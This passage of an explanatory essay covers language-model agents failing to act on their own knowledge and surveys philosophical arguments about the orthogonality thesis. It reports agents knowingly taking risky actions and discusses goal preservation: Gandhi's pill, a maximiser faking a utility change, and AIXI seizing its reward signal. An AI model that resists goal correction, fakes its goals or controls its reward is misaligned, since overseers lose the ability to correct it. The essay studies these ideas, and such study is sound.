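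Ignorance does less to explain the 104 trapped units. The agent had the relevant facts and cited the long waiting time at the port in the same explanation, but it drew the wrong conclusion.

### Splitting the loss in a maze

A written explanation may leave out things a model has represented internally. In the maze experiment with the key and the locked door, Okcu and colleagues instead estimated beliefs from the network's activity. They studied 3,194 moves by gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, on a single 9 × 9 layout. They compared the move the model made when forced to answer at once with the move it made after reasoning.

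Their measure of loss is regret, written Δ. It is the average amount by which the best move would have beaten the chosen one, over all the states the model might think it is in. Regret splits exactly into two parts, Δ = R + I:

R = maxₐ′ E[g(s, a′)] − E[g(s, a)]

I = E[maxₐ′ g(s, a′)] − maxₐ′ E[g(s, a′)]

Here a is the chosen move, g(s, a) is the value the model seems to place on the result of making that move in state s, and E averages over the model's estimated beliefs about s. R is the belief-action gap, and I is the value of knowing the state for certain. These are the same two terms that made up the recommender's shortfall earlier. The term I has the same form as the gain from free information in Good's theorem.

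| Average over all moves | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap, R | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the state, I | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total regret, Δ | 0.681 | 0.582 |

Reasoning improved R by bringing the model's moves closer to what was best given its beliefs, but it did not make those beliefs more accurate. In states held out from the probe's training, a probe identified the model's exact square 34.8% of the time before reasoning and only 13.1% afterwards.

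The changes in the model's preferred move fit this account. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at many points to ask for a move and for six facts about the current state. They recorded 682 changes in the preferred move, and only 14 of these coincided with any of the six answers changing from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In three cases they examined closely, the model correctly answered that a wall blocked its path and then walked into it.

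The text of the reasoning strongly influenced the move. When the researchers added a sentence claiming that the model's second choice was correct, the model always switched if it had put less than 70% on the move it was going to make, and it switched in 62.5% of cases even when it had put 95% or more on that move. A neutral sentence changed the move in 9.6% of cases. Editing the network's internal activity in the direction associated with a chosen move produced that move only 3.6% of the time, no better than a random edit of the same size. Information that researchers can read out of a network can therefore have little influence on what the network does, though other kinds of edit might have worked better. Deb and Krishnan describe a similar result from a study by Cheng, Fan and colleagues of how models use tools. Probes could read both the belief that a tool was needed and the decision to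 use it, but the two diverged in the network's later layers.

The drop in R needs some caution, because R depends on an accurate estimate of the model's preferences. The preferences that Okcu and colleagues inferred predicted 45% of moves after reasoning but only 29% before, compared with 25% for random guessing. Much of the large gap before reasoning could therefore come from a poor estimate of those preferences. In the states held out from the probes, total regret fell only from 0.700 to 0.670. Because the study used one small model and one maze, the split is more valuable as a method than as a finding about language models in general.

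### Does training close the gap?

The gap may be temporary. Pre-training teaches a model to continue text about good decisions, which is different from making them, and developers have only recently begun to train models heavily on acting. Gemma 2 dates from 2024, and some newer systems in the tests by Li, Krishnan and Padman had almost no trouble using facts to choose the right action when the rules were explicit.

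Some of the training results support the reply. When Schmied and colleagues trained a model on 32,000 games played by the UCB rule, it learned to play about as well as the rule. Reinforcement learning also improved their 2-billion-parameter Gemma model at noughts and crosses, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. Its average result against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75, and against a near-perfect opponent it went from losing nearly every game to drawing on average. When the researchers stopped listing the legal moves, its average against the random opponent reached only 0.45.

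*PaperGuide* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained small agents to answer questions about scientific papers. Such agents sometimes recognise that the answer must be in another section but then repeat the same failed search. The training made them write a plan first and rewarded both the plan and the answer. A score that combines accuracy with the number of steps rose by 5.5% for the 3-billion-parameter agent and 3.2% for the 7-billion-parameter one, without a loss of accuracy. We would expect this improvement if the agents acted more often on what they recognised, but better searching could also produce it.

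The same doubt applies to the noughts and crosses games. A model's score can improve because it understands the positions better, because it acts better on what it understands, or both.

The newest models may not fail with the buttons as Gemma 2 did. Schmied and colleagues tested only small and medium-sized models, though they expect their findings to hold for larger ones.

Other results suggest that training has not yet solved the problem. The four models in STOCKTAKE were all current in mid-2026, and even the best missed more than a third of the savings available to the oracle. Reinforcement learning can also reward exploring too little. Chen et al. (2026), in *When Greedy Wins*, found that agents trained to imitate the UCB rule could outperform it on average by exploring less. A player who stops exploring early does well in most short games but badly in the few where it never pressed the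 best button. Chen et al. therefore recommend judging such agents by more than average regret.

So training probably narrows the gap on tasks where the trainer can score the model's actions, and does so less reliably on other tasks. A direct test would measure the gap in one model, train that model to act, and then measure the gap again, but none of these experiments did this.

Besides training, a separate checker can reduce an agent's risky actions. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang et al., 2025) found that agents often carried out risky actions despite knowing about the risks, and held back in fewer than 26% of tests. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason, had the same problem. Tang et al. then added a checker, also based on a language model, that restated each proposed action in general terms and criticised it. This cut risky actions by 55.3% compared with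 agents that had only a plain prompt.

The risky actions are harder to interpret than the greedy presses. Gemma 2's instructions were to maximise its reward, so a greedy press was a mistake by that standard. An agent that knows an action is risky and takes it anyway may be failing to act on its goals, or its goals may give risk little weight compared with finishing the task. Closing the knowing-doing gap would make the agent safer in the first case. In the second there is no gap, and a more competent agent would take the same risk more effectively.

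## The thesis that any goal can go with any level of intelligence

An agent that knowingly takes a risk may not mind the risk, and according to the orthogonality thesis, more intelligence need not make it mind. Bostrom (2012) wrote in *The Superintelligent Will* that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". He pictures a graph with intelligence and final goals on orthogonal axes, meaning axes at right angles, where almost every point represents an agent that could exist. One such agent is a highly intelligent machine that only wants to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

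Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Some philosophers think real intelligence includes judging goals well. Bostrom replies that he wants to predict what machines will do, and that a machine with a worthless goal and excellent plans could still have a large effect on the world.

He also warns against generalising from people to machines. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains were nearly identical compared with the range of minds that could exist. Clever people mostly want recognisably human things, but they share an evolutionary history that a machine would lack.

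### Hume on belief and desire

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. A woman who believes that the kettle is boiling will get up only if she also wants something, such as a cup of tea. Hume thought this was also true of beliefs about what is good, so someone could believe that giving to charity is good and still keep all her money because she has no desire to do good. On his view, she can use reasoning to work out how to get what she wants, but reasoning can give her a new desire only if that desire serves one she already has. Decision theory similarly separates probabilities from utilities.

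If Hume was right, his theory answers the objection to the orthogonality thesis that a sufficiently intelligent agent would come to believe that cruelty is wrong, and that this belief would make it want to avoid cruelty. But Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. A moral belief might motivate an agent too weakly to overcome a stronger desire. An extremely intelligent agent might never acquire the beliefs that would motivate it. Or engineers might build a system so unlike a human that it has nothing we would call beliefs or desires, and still make it pursue any goal they chose.

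These replies have drawbacks. An agent whose moral beliefs only weakly oppose its main desire might spare people whenever doing so barely interfered with that desire, so it would be less single-minded than the sand-counter. An agent that predicts people very well would also know what they call wrong, so Bostrom can say it lacks the motivating belief only if he distinguishes knowing what people call wrong from understanding that it is wrong.

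In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, uses a different idea of Hume's, that no set of facts implies what anyone ought to do unless the premises already include an "ought". He needs only a weaker claim, that we can answer many factual questions without settling any question of value. One such question is how many paperclips a plan would produce, and a machine could choose its plans purely by the answers. It could take a person apart for raw materials without ever considering the value of human life. It would then not be disagreeing with anyone about that value, so its behaviour would be no evidence against moral facts.

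### An ideal agent with a separate reward

AIXI, a mathematical model that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, shows how an agent's intelligence can be separate from its goal. AIXI acts in an initially unknown environment and receives an observation and a numerical reward after each action.

AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could describe, and gives more weight to simpler ones. As *Quantum AIXI* (2025) explains, the starting weight of an environment is proportional to 2 to the power of −K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment with a 10-bit description starts with eight times the weight of one with a 13-bit description. Suppose AIXI then observes something that had a probability of 0.1 in the simpler environment and 0.9 in the other. The ratio of their weights changes from 8 : 1 to 0.8 : 0.9, so the more complex environment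 now has slightly more weight.

AIXI then follows the policy π, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest value of

V(π) = Σᵥ wᵥ Eᵥ[γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + γ₃r₃ + …].

Here wᵥ is the weight of environment v, and Eᵥ is the average result of following the policy there. The r terms are the rewards at each step, and the γ terms usually make later rewards count for less. The weights and predictions contain AIXI's knowledge, and the rewards supply its goal. Engineers could base the reward on the number of paperclips made or patients cured without changing how AIXI learns or plans.

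No computer can run AIXI exactly, but programmers have built approximations. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) reports that the same agent learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules.

The separation is incomplete, because AIXI also learns from its rewards. Nobody tells it the goal in advance, so it has to discover what brings rewards. More seriously, AIXI maximises the reward signal rather than what the engineers wanted the signal to measure. If it could control the signal, it might do that instead of curing patients. An AIXI rewarded for paperclips and an AIXI rewarded for cures arguably have the same final goal, a high reward. Yudkowsky accepts that it would be hard to make an agent of this design care about diamonds in the outside world, but the thesis requires only that an agent of some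 design could care about them.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, allow a wider range of goals by replacing the sum of rewards with any continuous utility function over the agent's whole history of actions and observations. They prove that a best policy still exists. "Continuous" means roughly that events in the very distant future can change the utility only slightly. Some goals don't meet this condition. For example, suppose an agent with unlimited time wants to press a button exactly once, as late as possible. Waiting another day is always better, but never pressing the button is a failure, so there is no best plan. The broader class still covers only goals about what the agent does and observes, not about the world beyond its sensors.

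### Armstrong's argument

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong, writing at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tries to extend the argument from ideal agents to ones that could really exist. He concedes at the start that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally, and defends a narrower claim, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is not too complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. He leaves out agents of low intelligence because it's always possible to make an agent less intelligent.

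The argument starts with purely theoretical cases. Engineers can turn any measurable goal into a reward signal, and AIXI would pursue that signal better than almost any other agent. Armstrong also imagines a supercomputer outside the universe that has unlimited computing power, predicts the future and advises an obedient agent inside the universe. The worry about sensors applies less to this version, because the supercomputer predicts the world itself.

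Next, he imagines asking one of these ideal agents to design an AI that would serve the agent's goal and could exist in our world, even though the agent itself could not. The agent would design the most effective AI that physics allows. If the agent could succeed, then a highly intelligent real-world AI with that goal is possible.

Armstrong then asks what someone would have to believe in order to deny this. They would have to hold that for some goal G, no efficient real-world system can pursue G. It would follow that:

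- a designer with unlimited intelligence and resources would fail to produce one;
- a human society with a million years, huge resources and a strong motive to build one would also fail;
- no training by rewards and no course of evolution could produce one;
- a rich human society that badly wanted to achieve G could not pursue it efficiently, since Armstrong counts a society as a kind of agent.

He finds all these claims extraordinarily strong, and thinks the last one contradicts what we know about human nature.

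Someone who rejects the thesis can accept the thought experiment and say that even the ideal designer would fail, because no such AI is possible. The argument doesn't refute them, but it shows how strong a claim they have to make. The example of the society is also weaker than Armstrong suggests. If people made paperclips because someone paid or threatened them, making paperclips would be only an instrumental goal. Their success would show that people can pursue a pointless goal competently, not that they could want it for its own sake. Few pointless goals would hold a society together for long without the pay or the threat.

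Armstrong also describes ways people could give an AI different goals. If the AI has an explicit utility function, its programmers can replace it with another. Otherwise, they could copy the goals of any human, and humans have included saints, serial killers and people who enjoyed watching executions. They could also combine a capable AI with a simple monitor that punishes it whenever it fails to serve a goal G. The capable part would act only to avoid punishment, as an employee may work only for the salary, but the whole system would pursue G.

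For superhuman systems, Armstrong relies partly on an oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the consequences of decisions. If engineers connected the oracle to a human-level AI with goal G, the human-level AI could ask what each of its options would lead to and choose the one that best served G. Together, the two would form a superintelligent system with goal G. Anyone who denies this is possible must claim that nobody could build the oracle, even though every superintelligence needs to predict the consequences of its own actions. The argument fits Richens and colleagues' observation that an accurate world model can serve any well-defined objective.

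However, the human-level AI has to think of options before it can ask about them. A beginner at chess could ask about all thirty moves in a position, but nobody could list every possible way to run a company. To act with superhuman skill, the pair would need an oracle that can also search for good plans. Armstrong says his arguments make the thesis more likely for agents we could build, but do not prove it.

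### Four claims under one name

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for at least four claims about a highly intelligent mind with a bad or pointless goal: that such a mind is possible, that it is no harder to build than a well-meaning one, that current training methods are likely to produce one, and that it would keep its goal if it could modify itself. Bostrom's thesis is only about possibility. He adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligence a particular goal might not be easy, even for someone who knew how to build the intelligence.

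Yudkowsky goes further. In what he calls the strong form of the thesis, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake need not be inefficient or have any strange blind spot, and the only difficulty it faces is the difficulty of the goal itself. He asks us to imagine that aliens offer a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them, and we would still remember to eat and do useful research along the way. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason in the same way. Some goals are impossible for any agent, whatever the reward, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

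This supports the claim that a pointless goal doesn't make an agent worse at thinking, but it doesn't show how to give an agent such a goal. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with human-like values. That is plausible if programmers write the goal down, but less clear for a language model, which acquires its tendencies from human text and from feedback.

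Showing that an agent with a given level of intelligence could have any goal doesn't show how likely each goal is. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses defenders of the thesis of arguing for possibility and then treating the result as a claim about likelihood. One of its examples is Armstrong's statement that high intelligence places "extremely little constraint" on an agent's goals. A reader could take this to mean that an intelligent agent is about equally likely to have any goal, which his arguments don't show.

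Yudkowsky argues from the number of possible minds. If it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible minds, so a claim that at least one of them has some property has that many chances to be true. He admits that this reasoning works for any property. We also can't use it to predict what training will produce, because training does not sample possible minds at random.

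*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that a complete separation of intelligence from values is highly unrealistic. In evolved creatures, what an animal learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a good reason to expect some combinations of intelligence and goals more than others, at least in animals, but it does not make the others impossible. Armstrong accepts that real developers will aim for a narrow range of goals. For them, he says, the thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the thesis in similarly modest terms. Evidence about which combinations are likely in AI systems has to come from studying how training affects goals.

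To illustrate why an agent would keep its goals, Yudkowsky imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse it because he doesn't want people to die and can see that he would kill them if he took it. Understanding the pill better would only give him a clearer reason to refuse. A paperclip maximiser would likewise refuse to become benevolent, because it would then make fewer paperclips. Bostrom calls this motive to preserve one's current goals "goal-content integrity".

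The argument assumes that the agent can foresee the effect of a change, judges the change by its present goal and can prevent it. A badly designed agent might change its goal by accident while trying to improve its planning, and developers can retrain a model even when this works against its present goal. Researchers have designed mathematical agents that keep their goals when they rewrite themselves. According to Yudkowsky, these designs let the designer choose any utility function, but as of early 2017 they needed impractical amounts of computing time. He also reports that Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, thought it possible that only some goals would be stable in powerful real systems, perhaps only goals about the system's own sense data. Human-friendly goals might then be unstable.

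| Argument | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hume's theory of motivation | Possibility | Whether the theory is true |
| AIXI | Possibility, for goals about the agent's own inputs | Goals about the outside world, and limited computing power |
| Armstrong's ideal designer and oracle | Possibility in the real world | Whether the designer would succeed, and whether anyone could build the oracle |
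| Yudkowsky's paid paperclip makers | No extra difficulty in thinking | How to give an agent the goal |
| Number of possible minds | Possibility | Which minds training produces |
| Gandhi's pill | Stability | Accidents, retraining and pressure from others |

None of these arguments supports the claim about likelihood.

### When rivals make an agent change its goal

Other agents can give an agent a reason to change its own goal. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. They distinguish two versions of the thesis:

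- **Strong orthogonality:** in every environment, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal.
- **Weak orthogonality:** for more or less any level of intelligence and any final goal, there is at least one environment in which the two are compatible.

This distinction differs from Yudkowsky's, whose strong form is about difficulty. Miller and colleagues accept the weak version and offer counterexamples to the strong one.

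In one example, a paperclip maximiser tries to get a woman called Alice to cooperate by promising her a reward. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the machine gets 100 paperclips if she cooperates and 10 if she refuses, and that the reward would use up 20. Once Alice has cooperated, the machine would have more paperclips if it broke its promise. Alice foresees this and refuses, so the machine gets 10. But suppose the machine can rewrite its utility function to include a large penalty for breaking promises, and Alice can check that it has done so. She then cooperates, and the machine gives her the reward and has 80 paperclips left, so it serves its original goal better by changing that goal than by keeping it.

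The machine could not get this result just by acting as if its goal had changed, because Alice responds to the utility function itself. Miller and colleagues therefore give three conditions that usually have to hold for an agent to change its own utility function. The agent must expect the change to serve its present goal, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to observe its utility function at least partly.

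The same reasoning applies to bargaining. If two agents have to agree on how to split $100 and one of them would hate to get less than $80, the other will probably accept $20. If both have this preference, they get nothing. An agent might also give itself a strong aversion to paying blackmailers, so that nobody tries to blackmail it. A smarter agent would be better at seeing which changes to its preferences are worthwhile, so its final goal would depend on its intelligence. Miller and colleagues therefore think these examples contradict strong orthogonality.

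In their most extreme case, many agents with the same technology compete for scarce resources, and any agent that falls slightly behind dies. Suppose each agent can devote a share p of its utility function to being an attractive ally and a frightening enemy, and that a higher p brings more resources. If the agents cannot agree on a limit, competition pushes p towards 1, so agents that began with very different goals could end up with nearly the same one.

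Miller and colleagues weakened some of these claims before publication. The January 2020 preprint's title mentioned the thesis without qualification, although the text already limited the counterexamples to the strong version. They added "Strong" to the title for the version published in the journal *Philosophies* that December. They also stressed that agents might not converge on one goal, and that their analysis did not weaken the arguments about the risks of AGI.

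The examples challenge whether an intelligent agent would keep a given goal more than whether it could have that goal. The paperclip maximiser is already intelligent before it changes its goal, so its intelligence and its original goal are compatible at that point. It changes its goal because Alice has something it wants and can inspect its code, not because it has realised that paperclips are pointless. Miller and colleagues note that an agent would prefer to fake the change if it could, and that an agent that quickly became more powerful than everyone else would probably not change at all.

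Such changes also do not reliably lead to good goals. In another of their stories, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each agrees to value both products equally. A powerful agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens them with war unless they adopt its values. They agree, because the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips under their new goals. The paperclip maximiser now works against paperclips, although each change was reasonable by the goal it had at the time. It could have prevented this by refusing any later change that its original goal would reject, but its allies would then have had less reason to trust it.

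### Goals that do not fit the thesis

Bostrom's "more or less" allows for exceptions. A very simple system, such as a thermostat, cannot have a very complex goal, because it cannot store or use one. Armstrong adds that even an intelligent agent could not function if it took twenty years to check what its goal was. If human values are complex, an agent may need considerable intelligence to have good goals, but that intelligence would not be enough to produce them.

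A brilliant agent could have the goal of being stupid, but it would use its intelligence to get rid of that intelligence, so the combination wouldn't last. Armstrong observes that it is also hard to see how such an agent would have become intelligent. The example suggests that some combinations of goal and intelligence are possible but unlikely.

Other goals refer to the agent's own reasoning. Armstrong's example is an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of the more intelligent being it could become. The logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. If the agent becomes that being, its own rules cannot prove the statement it wants to prove. A simpler example, from Yudkowsky, is wanting to make paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips. Such goals restrict how the agent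 may think as well as what it should bring about, so there may be no mind that fits them. Some moral aims have a similar form, such as wanting to help people out of concern for them rather than fear.

An agent can also have a goal it cannot achieve, so an impossible goal is not automatically an exception to the thesis. Armstrong points out that someone could try to disprove a basic law of logic, and that mathematicians have occasionally attempted something close to this. Häggström examined self-referring goals and several other challenges in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019), and judged these challenges far from conclusive.

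New knowledge can also undermine a goal. Miller and colleagues describe an agent that wants as many souls as possible to go to heaven and then works out that heaven does not exist. Researchers call this an ontological crisis, because the agent's goal refers to something missing from its improved picture of the world. If the agent keeps its old utility function, every action scores the same, since none sends a soul to heaven. The old goal can no longer guide its choices, and the discovery does not establish which goal it should adopt instead. What the agent does next depends on how its designers built it.

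## The objection that intelligence includes judging goals well

Some philosophers count the ability to judge goals as part of intelligence, an ability that Bostrom's definition leaves out. They think a highly intelligent agent could find out that its goal, although achievable, is not worth pursuing, and would then give it up. This is different from finding out that a goal is impossible, as when an agent that wants souls to reach heaven learns that heaven does not exist. On this view, a machine that turned the world into paperclips would not be very intelligent, however good its plans were.

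The argument for this view needs four premises:

1. Some goals are more worth pursuing than others, whatever a particular agent happens to want.
2. A system that is good enough at integrating knowledge would learn which goals these are.
3. Learning this would give the system some motivation to pursue them.
4. That motivation would outweigh the system's other aims.

If all four premises are true, an agent with enough knowledge will have good aims, and the orthogonality thesis is false for very intelligent agents. The argument fails if any premise is false, so someone who gives each premise a 70% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, should give all four about a 24% chance.

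Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls a similar set of claims the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He lists three claims rather than four because he combines the two about motivation. He doubts that all three are true, but says that philosophers disagree so much about each one that nobody should give the combination a probability of zero.

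### Truths about what is worth wanting

Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a desire can be irrational in itself. He imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the usual way, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. He knows that the agony will hurt as much as it would on a Wednesday, and that he will mind it when Tuesday comes. He makes no mistake about the facts or about how to get what he wants, but his preference still seems wrong. If it is, at least one truth about what is worth caring about does not depend on what he wants.

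An anti-realist, who thinks there are no such truths, can say that we find the man's preference absurd because we all care about our pain on every day of the week, and that evolution would have quickly removed any creature that didn't. The philosopher Simon Blackburn, whom Häggström quotes, says that when realists such as Parfit insist that it is *true* that one must not stomp on babies, they are often doing little more than thumping the table. Blackburn is just as certain that stomping on babies is wrong, but he denies that the word "true" adds anything.

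Parfit's example also concerns a man's own pain. Someone could agree that ignoring one's own agony is irrational but deny that ignoring a stranger's is. The argument about AI depends on the claim that ignoring others' pain is irrational, since a machine might have no pain of its own.

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) say that moral anti-realism would be awkward for people who warn that AI could wipe out humanity. They argue that if no goal is better than another, calling extinction a "risk" only reports the speaker's own ethics, and there is no way to discuss the matter with someone who would welcome it. Häggström, who is very sceptical about moral realism, calls this a straw man and says he discusses the pros and cons of ethical positions almost daily. Such discussions can work because people already share many concerns and can show each other what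 those concerns imply, but a paperclip maximiser might share none of them.

Premise 1 also leaves open what the truths are, and they might not favour people. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best. Häggström cites a passage in which Bostrom supposes that only pleasure has value. A superintelligence that learned this and acted on it would convert matter into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are far from the best arrangement, so it would convert them too. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which humans and animals keep the Milky Way while almost all of the accessible universe goes to pleasure. But this assumes that people still have a say in what the machine values, and they might not if all four premises held.

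### Moral questions have no answer key

The best evidence for premise 2 is that people seem to learn about right and wrong by combining facts. Suppose a woman opposes cruelty because it causes pain, and then learns that fish feel pain. She may conclude that some kinds of fishing are wrong, which neither belief supports alone. Müller and Cannon point out that people can reflect on their goals and revise them, even someone brought up to count grains of sand. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as one that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. Ethics is one of these domains, so Müller and Cannon expect a superintelligence to be better at this kind of reflection than we are.

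However, moral questions provide very little feedback. Training corrects a network whenever it predicts a taxi's next turn wrongly, but nothing similar happens after a mistaken moral judgement. Developers can check a system's answers against what people call wrong, but this only corrects its beliefs about people's opinions. If most people are mistaken about some moral question, a system trained this way will learn their mistake.

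A defender could reply that mathematicians don't observe numbers either, yet they make discoveries by looking for proofs and contradictions. Careful thought can expose contradictions in moral views too, but removing them isn't enough to produce good aims, because an agent that wants only to count sand can be consistent. The woman in the example reached a new moral conclusion because she already opposed cruelty.

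Häggström adds that being able to consider a claim is different from being able to come to believe it. A superintelligence could consider anything humans can, including the claim that killing people is wrong. Whether it would believe that claim depends on whether the claim is true. It could also consider the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, but greater intelligence would make it less likely to believe this. If there are no moral truths, a very intelligent agent might reject moral claims for the same reason. So premise 2 cannot support premise 1.

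### Knowing what is right and not caring

Moral internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is thereby at least somewhat motivated to do it. Ordinary life offers some support for this. If a friend says that eating meat is wrong but orders steak every evening without reluctance or guilt, we start to doubt that she means it. We also expect her behaviour to change if someone argues her out of a moral view, without anyone having to change her desires separately.

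The main difficulty is how a belief could do this. Michael Smith's part of *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989) begins with three claims that each seem plausible:

- Moral judgements express beliefs.
- Anyone who makes a moral judgement necessarily has some motivating reason to act on it.
- Motivating reasons consist partly of desires.

Together, these claims imply that certain beliefs always come with desires, and Hume's theory rules this out. One way to save Hume's theory is to say that moral judgements express attitudes instead of beliefs, but then it is unclear how a system could discover them by learning facts. Another is to give up internalism, but that means giving up premise 3 too. The four-premise argument therefore works only if Hume's theory is false.

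Humeans can explain many of the cases that seem to count against them. David Lewis, who defended Hume's theory, describes someone on a hiring committee who votes for a candidate she can't stand because she believes he is slightly better at philosophy. Her belief about what is good seems to have overcome her desires. Lewis answers that some desires are warm, such as wanting a pleasant colleague, while others are cold, such as wanting to hire the best person, and that she acted on a cold one. On this account, an agent without that cold desire could share her belief and vote the other way.

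The usual counterexample to internalism is the amoralist, who understands that an act is wrong and does not care at all. Häggström imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to win at Go. It can conclude that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments, or would reduce the total of pleasure minus suffering, and still go ahead because it cares only about Go.

In "Skepticism about Practical Reason" (1986), Christine Korsgaard gives internalists a way to answer such cases. She points out that rage, grief or depression can stop people from taking even the obvious means to their own ends. Nobody concludes that they have no reason to take them. A reason has to be capable of moving a *rational* person, so if it doesn't move someone, the fault may be in the person. The amoralist might therefore have a reason to be moral and be irrational in ignoring it.

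If Korsgaard is right, a fully rational agent would not be an amoralist. But the machine Bostrom worries about needs to be good only at prediction and planning. It could be irrational in Korsgaard's sense and still play Go extremely well. A defender of the objection would have to show that nobody could build an excellent planner without also making it rational in Korsgaard's sense.

Some internalists reply that the amoralist doesn't believe the act is wrong, and knows only that other people call it "wrong". This reply rescues premise 3 but makes premise 2 harder to defend. If moral knowledge is only knowledge of facts about people, suffering and social rules, a capable system could probably acquire it, but might not care. If moral knowledge also requires caring, the system could learn all those facts and still lack it. The argument needs a single kind of knowledge that a system would be sure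 to learn and sure to care about.

Internalism alone doesn't establish premise 4. Smith describes the motivating reason that comes with a moral judgement as "not necessarily overriding". A smoker can believe that she ought to stop, feel some motivation to stop, and still light another cigarette. Philosophers call this weakness of will. A machine could also have conflicting aims. If its designers gave a very large weight to winning at Go, that aim would always override a small moral motivation. A defender of premise 4 might reply that people are weak because they get tired or have cravings, and that a machine would have neither, but a machine doesn't have to be tired to have conflicting aims.

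Müller and Cannon consider whether weakness of will could rescue the case for existential risk. They question whether an agent can have moral insight without being motivated by it, and add that anyone who assumes this is possible would no longer need the orthogonality thesis. This last point seems mistaken, because the thesis includes the possibility of an extremely intelligent agent that knows its goal is bad and pursues it anyway.

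### Lewis's proof against desire as belief

In "Desire as Belief" (1988) and a sequel in 1996, Lewis turned one version of the anti-Humean view into a formula and tried to refute it. The proposal is that a rational agent wants something exactly as much as she believes it to be good:

V(A) = P(A is good).

V(A) is how much an agent wants A to be true, on a scale from 0 to 1. P is probability, as before. If the formula is right, the agent's beliefs about what is good determine her desires.

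*Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* (Campbell 2017) sets out the simpler 1996 proof step by step. In a made-up example, Ann wonders whether the council will build a library and whether the library would be good. At first, she thinks all four combinations are equally likely.

| | It would be good | It would not be good |
|---|---|---|
| The council builds it | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The council does not build it | 0.25 | 0.25 |

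The probability that the library would be good is 0.5, so by the formula she wants it to degree 0.5. Then a friend on the council tells her that the council will certainly build the library if it is a bad idea. This rules out the bottom right cell and leaves each of the others with a probability of 1/3. The probability that the library would be good rises to 2/3, so her desire for it should also rise to 2/3.

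Next, she learns that the council will build the library. Only the top row remains, and the probability that the library is good falls to 1/2. By the formula, her desire should also fall to 1/2. But in the decision theory Lewis uses, learning that A is true never changes V(A), because V(A) already measures how good things would be if A were true. Her desire would have to both stay at 2/3 and fall to 1/2, which is impossible.

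Lewis concluded that we should give up the formula and keep the standard rules for updating probabilities. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit, 2004) argues that the proof also defeats looser versions of the formula, in which desire is only close to the degree of belief or proportional to it, because the gap between the two can be large.

Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, answered the original 1988 paper by changing the formula to

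V(A) = P(A is good, given that A happens).

This removes the contradiction. In the example, the probability that the library is good, given that the council builds it, starts at 1/2 and none of the news changes it, so Ann's desire doesn't change either.

Lewis replied that this formula amounts to a much stronger view. As Campbell reconstructs the reply, the formula requires one objective good, the same for every rational agent, and each agent would want A to the extent that A makes this good likely. Two rational agents with the same evidence and the same starting assumptions would then always want the same things. Lewis had set out to refute a more modest view, which lets such agents want different things. He thought the stronger view was comparatively unproblematic as a theory and did not try to refute it.

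The four-premise argument needs this stronger view, because it implies that very knowledgeable agents would come to have the same good aims. Lewis's proof therefore does not refute the argument. Decision theory allows a link between probabilities and utilities but gives no reason to think one exists.

Hájek and Pettit avoid the contradiction in a different way. Lewis assumed that "A is good" is the same claim for everyone at all times. If it instead means something like "I approve of A", the claim changes when the agent's state of mind changes, and the proof no longer shows that belief and desire cannot always match. Lewis had foreseen this reply and thought it too easy, but Hájek and Pettit answer that it succeeds even if it is easy.

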